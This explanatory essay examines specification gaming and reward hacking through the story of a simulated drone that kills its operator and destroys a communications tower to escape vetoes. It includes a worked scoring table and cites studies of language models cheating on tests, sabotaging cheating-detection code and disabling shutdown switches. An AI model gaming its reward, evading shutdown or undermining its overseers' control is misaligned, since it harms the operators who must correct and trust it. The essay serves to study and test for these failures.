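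Some people also rely too little on newer AI. In DARPA tests of AI assistants for fighter pilots, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An enemy could encourage this reaction. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends exploiting the weaknesses of an opponent's AI, partly to make the opponent distrust it. A few well-publicised deceptions might persuade troops to abandon a system that works most of the time.

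The caution implies that testers need more than an average score on familiar data. They need to deliberately vary the angle, weather and background, and check whether the system's confidence falls along with its accuracy. They also need attackers who can make many attempts and adapt to each defence, since KataGo's repairs looked successful until somebody trained a new opponent. The results apply only to the system and setting tested, as the two figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show, so a major change to either calls for another test.

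The warning favours using AI for tasks whose results people can check before any harm is done. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an Air Force official responsible for battle-network programmes, argued for narrow uses in which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. Speed makes this difficult. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans that AI produced in eight seconds, the checking takes ten minutes, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person approving a strike sees only the same outdated record that the software used.

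## Unexpected strategies: what the drone story was meant to show

A system can recognise its targets reliably, resist every attempt to trick it and still do something its designers never wanted. Robinson and Bridgewater's sentence about "highly unexpected strategies" and the drone story that follows it both describe this kind of failure. Engineers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system scores well on its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

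*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block into place was difficult, and the arm learned to flip it over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

### Success at the wrong goal

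A brittle system fails to reach the goal its designers set. The Air Force targeting program, for instance, had a sensible goal but failed to meet it when the camera angle changed. The robot arm did reach its goal, but its designers had set the wrong one. Krakovna and colleagues blame behaviour like the arm's on the way people specify the task, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm.

More varied training data often makes a program less brittle, but a better learning algorithm can make specification gaming worse because it may find an intricate shortcut that a weaker one would miss. Gaming is also harder to detect from a score. Brittleness lowers the score once testers vary the conditions, but gaming raises it, so testers have to watch what the system does or measure the intended result separately.

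Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested separately for models doing well by the wrong measure. They had language models move an agent around small grids, most of which had a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers really wanted. In a grid with a hazardous shortcut, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward but only 13.4 on the hidden score, because it took the shortcut. The same model also failed in a grid where it had no wrong measure to exploit, because the reward matched the designers' aim. The difficulty there came from changed conditions, and the model averaged −34 out of a possible 40 or so. In one run it misjudged its position and walked into lava.

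### The drone story in numbers

Hamilton gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose there are ten SAM sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. Suppose also that a veto blocks the drone's weapon for that site, but the drone may fire if it receives no message from the operator.

| What the drone does | 10 points per site | Also −50 for killing the operator | Also −10, not +10, for each vetoed site |
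|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and destroys seven sites | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and destroys all ten | 100 | 50 | −10 |
| Cuts communications and destroys all ten | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Under the original scoring, obeying leaves the drone 30 points worse off. The 50-point penalty makes killing the operator not worthwhile, but the drone can cut communications without penalty and still score 100. Hamilton described this sequence, with the communications tower as the second target.

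The 50-point penalty deters the drone only if the operator would issue fewer than five vetoes, because killing the operator gains the drone 10 points for each veto prevented. With six vetoes, the drone earns 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator.

Both problems arise because the drone earns points for destroying a site whether or not the operator has vetoed the strike. The trainers penalised one way of escaping the veto, but the drone still gained by escaping it. If striking a vetoed site loses points, as in the last column, the drone has nothing to gain from silencing the operator.

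That repair works only if the scoring program can identify which sites the operator has refused, or would have refused, even when the message never arrives. If it deducts points only for vetoes the drone receives, the drone can again earn 100 points by cutting communications early. A stricter rule would award points only for strikes the operator has approved and deduct them for all others. A drone that cut communications would then do best by not firing, which would score zero.

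The drone could exploit even the stricter rule. Turning the three refusals into approvals would earn it another 30 points, so if it reported on the sites, it could gain by making them look more threatening. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case with a simulated robot hand. People judged from a camera view whether the hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

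### What would have to be true

The arithmetic shows that the attack would pay, but not that a real drone would ever carry it out. As a prediction about a drone in service, the story depends on four premises:

1. The reward ignores vetoes.
2. The simulation lets the drone attack the operator or the tower, and the attack frees it to fire.
3. Training finds that attack.
4. Nobody notices before the drone enters service.

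Designers often leave conditions out of rewards, usually because they didn't think of them. Forgetting the veto would still be a strange mistake, since the veto is the main safeguard in the scenario. The clumsy repair is easier to believe, because trainers who had just watched the drone kill its operator would naturally penalise that act and might not think about the tower until the drone had destroyed it.

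The simulated attack is less likely than it sounds, because a simulation contains only what somebody has programmed. The operator and the tower would have to exist in it as objects that a missile can destroy, and destroying them would have to stop the vetoes. Programmers who wanted to teach a drone to find missile sites would have little reason to build any of this. A real tower is vulnerable whether or not anyone planned for it. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent cannot interfere with the specification of its own task, which is true in a sealed simulator but not in the outside world.

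The attack also makes sense only if the drone could not fire after a "no" but could fire if the operator was silent, as in the worked example. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the "final go/no go", which suggests that the drone needed approval for each strike. In that case, killing the operator would have ended the approvals, and the drone would have earned nothing. If the drone could fire whatever the operator said, it could have ignored the refusals and left the operator alone. The War Zone raised part of this problem at the time when it asked whether the system had been free to rewrite its own parameters. It also suggested that a separate kill switch, or a way to shut off the weapons or engines directly, might have prevented the attack.

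Whether the drone would learn to attack the operator depends on the size of the simulation. Reinforcement learning typically starts from more or less random actions and makes those that lead to high scores more likely. The drone would have to hit the operator by chance, perhaps several times, before training could reinforce the behavior. That could happen quickly in a small simulation with few targets, and might never happen in a large one.

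Scharre doubted the story's account of how the drone arrives at its strategy. He told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learning agents often do surprising things, but that this rarely involves "some higher-level understanding" followed by an attack on the controller. More often they take directions literally or find a flaw in the reward. This is a good objection to Hamilton's wording, that the system "started realising" the operator was in its way, but a weaker one to the outcome, because a drone that found the attack by accident would behave the same way without understanding anything. Scharre also called the story "a good thought experiment".

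His objection is also weaker now than it was in 2023. Language models learn about operators, radio links and scores during training, before they are given a task. A model controlling a drone might therefore work out the attack from a description of the drone's situation, without first discovering it by chance.

The hardest premise to accept is that nobody would notice an attack this blatant. In Hamilton's account, the trainers notice both attacks while the drone is still in simulation. But Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Stratton and Kehrt that it is very difficult to test such systems in all the environments that matter, which leaves them prone to "unanticipated consequences". A less obvious strategy could well go unnoticed in testing. Suppose the drone learned to approach the missile sites from behind a ridge, where the operator's signal could not reach it.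 It would score the same 100 points, and the trainers might blame the terrain for the lost signal.

Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the scenario "couldn't have happened", then added more cautiously that he did not think it could have happened "the way it was described". The Pentagon review he trusted is a reason to doubt that such a drone would enter service, but it does not determine what a drone with a badly designed scoring system does in a simulator. Hamilton was talking about the simulator when he replied that the outcome was plausible even without a test.

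The two men can therefore both be right. If a reward ignores vetoes and a simulator allows the attack, a capable learning algorithm would tend towards Hamilton's outcome. No public evidence shows that any Air Force project has met both conditions. The science magazine Undark later suggested that the scenario might not be so far-fetched, but it relied partly on Hamilton's own phrase "plausible outcome", which is not independent support.

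### Where the thought experiment came from

Hamilton said the thought experiment came from "outside the military", but nobody appears to have traced its source. Tom's Hardware compared it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* cited a 2016 OpenAI paper as an earlier example of similar behaviour. Neither outlet showed that Hamilton had used these sources.

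Shanahan first guessed that Hamilton meant a "BOGGSAT", military slang for a bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table talking through a what-if. In that case, the scenario would probably have originated inside the military, contrary to Hamilton's account.

The central idea is too common to trace to a single author. AI researchers had been writing for years about machines with an incentive to disable their own off switches, and one of the test grids that DeepMind researchers published in 2017 is built around that problem. The idea appeared in science fiction much earlier. In Fredric Brown's 1954 story "Answer", a man leaps to switch off an all-powerful computer, and a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

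### Games and a simulated dogfight

The mechanism behind the drone story has long been seen in games. In Coast Runners, a boat-racing game, designers wanted an agent to finish the course quickly and gave it extra points for hitting green blocks along the way, according to Krakovna and colleagues. The agent instead went round in circles, hitting the same blocks. Like the points for SAM sites, the points for blocks were a proxy for what the designers wanted, and the agent could earn them without achieving it.

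Scharre's favourite example is a program that learned to play Tetris, a game in which the player loses when the falling bricks pile up to the top of the screen. It paused the game before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose. Scharre described it as a reinforcement learning bot, but the best-known program to do this, from 2013, worked differently. It used a recording of a person playing to infer which numbers in the console's memory should increase, then searched for sequences of button presses that increased them. It played Tetris badly, without clearing a single line. It paused because its search rated the other possible futures worse, which required no insight into the game.

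DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials in 2020 were closer to Hamilton's own work. Companies built AI agents to fly simulated fighters against one another. According to *AI Versus Ace*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an agent from the contractor Heron Systems beat those of seven other companies and then an experienced human pilot. The winning agent made head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots because the aircraft can easily collide.

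It is debatable whether this was specification gaming. The agent broke no rule it had been given, because the contest did not impose the training rules that exist to keep pilots alive in practice. The tactic was a useful result if DARPA wanted to know what wins a simulated gunfight, but it would be a serious fault in an agent meant to be a safe sparring partner for air force pilots.

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum for this reason. They put Move 37 at the good end. The Go program AlphaGo played that move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, where it astonished human experts and proved pivotal. They concede that no objective test separates such moves from tricks like flipping the Lego block. The editors' sentence about "highly unexpected strategies" covers both kinds, and an air force would want to keep some of those strategies.

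### Reward hacking in language models

Since 2025 the most important evidence has come from language models that write and run code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the timing instead. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, it tried to cheat in 8 of 1,087 runs (below 1%). METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because the model could see how the scoring worked.

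o3 also gave signs of recognising what it was doing. When METR asked it whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. The Tetris program had no concept of a user. Scharre's description of agents that merely take directions literally therefore fits o3 less well, although an answer to a question is weak evidence about what produced the behaviour.

*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong, compared o3 with four other models in four scenarios. Two of the scenarios adapted an experiment in which a model has to let somebody shut it down partway through its work, so they are closer to the drone story than a coding test is. Overall, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.5 cheated less than Claude 3.7. The ranking is only a rough check on METR's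 result, because the testers relied on a single prompt to Claude 3.5, one of the models tested, to judge each scenario.

Anthropic later tested whether cheating on a score leads to worse behaviour. In an experiment published in November 2025, researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harmful things that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage that code about 12% of the time.

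Of these results, this one most resembles the attack on the communication tower, because the model weakened a means of controlling it. However, the researchers had deliberately supplied the knowledge and the opportunity. They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely stopped the wider misbehaviour, though the cheating continued.

Çağatan and Zhao's grids offer a more direct comparison. In one, which resembles the drone's situation, the agent has to cross a square where it may be shut down, and it can press a button that disables the shutdown. None of the four models earned a high visible reward there, so none gained from disabling the switch as Hamilton's drone did. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score for accepting interruption, but only because it misidentified the shutdown square as an object to collect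 and walked into it. After being stopped, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

Some of their other results are also weaker evidence of gaming than they first appear. The prompts did not state the goal, so a model could break a rule it had not been given. In a grid version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow to collect its points, but it earned only 9 of about 50 possible points of visible reward, which is closer to playing badly than to gaming the reward. Telling another model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without that instruction, so the missing instruction explains only part of the failure.

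When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the grids by reinforcement learning, the visible reward rose but the hidden score did not improve. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before discovering the safe alternative. Changing the prompts and encouraging more exploration did not solve the problem. The result supports the drone story in that training on a bad reward is unlikely to correct itself, but it also suggests that a drone that quickly learned to destroy the seven permitted sites might settle into that routine and never try attacking the tower.

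These experiments show that the mechanism Hamilton described is real and persists in capable modern systems. The rates they measured cannot be applied to an Air Force drone, because they come from programming tasks and toy grids that researchers often chose because they were exploitable. Estimating the risk for a particular drone would require knowing how its designers score a vetoed strike, what its simulator allows it to destroy, and whether its weapons stay locked when the radio link fails.
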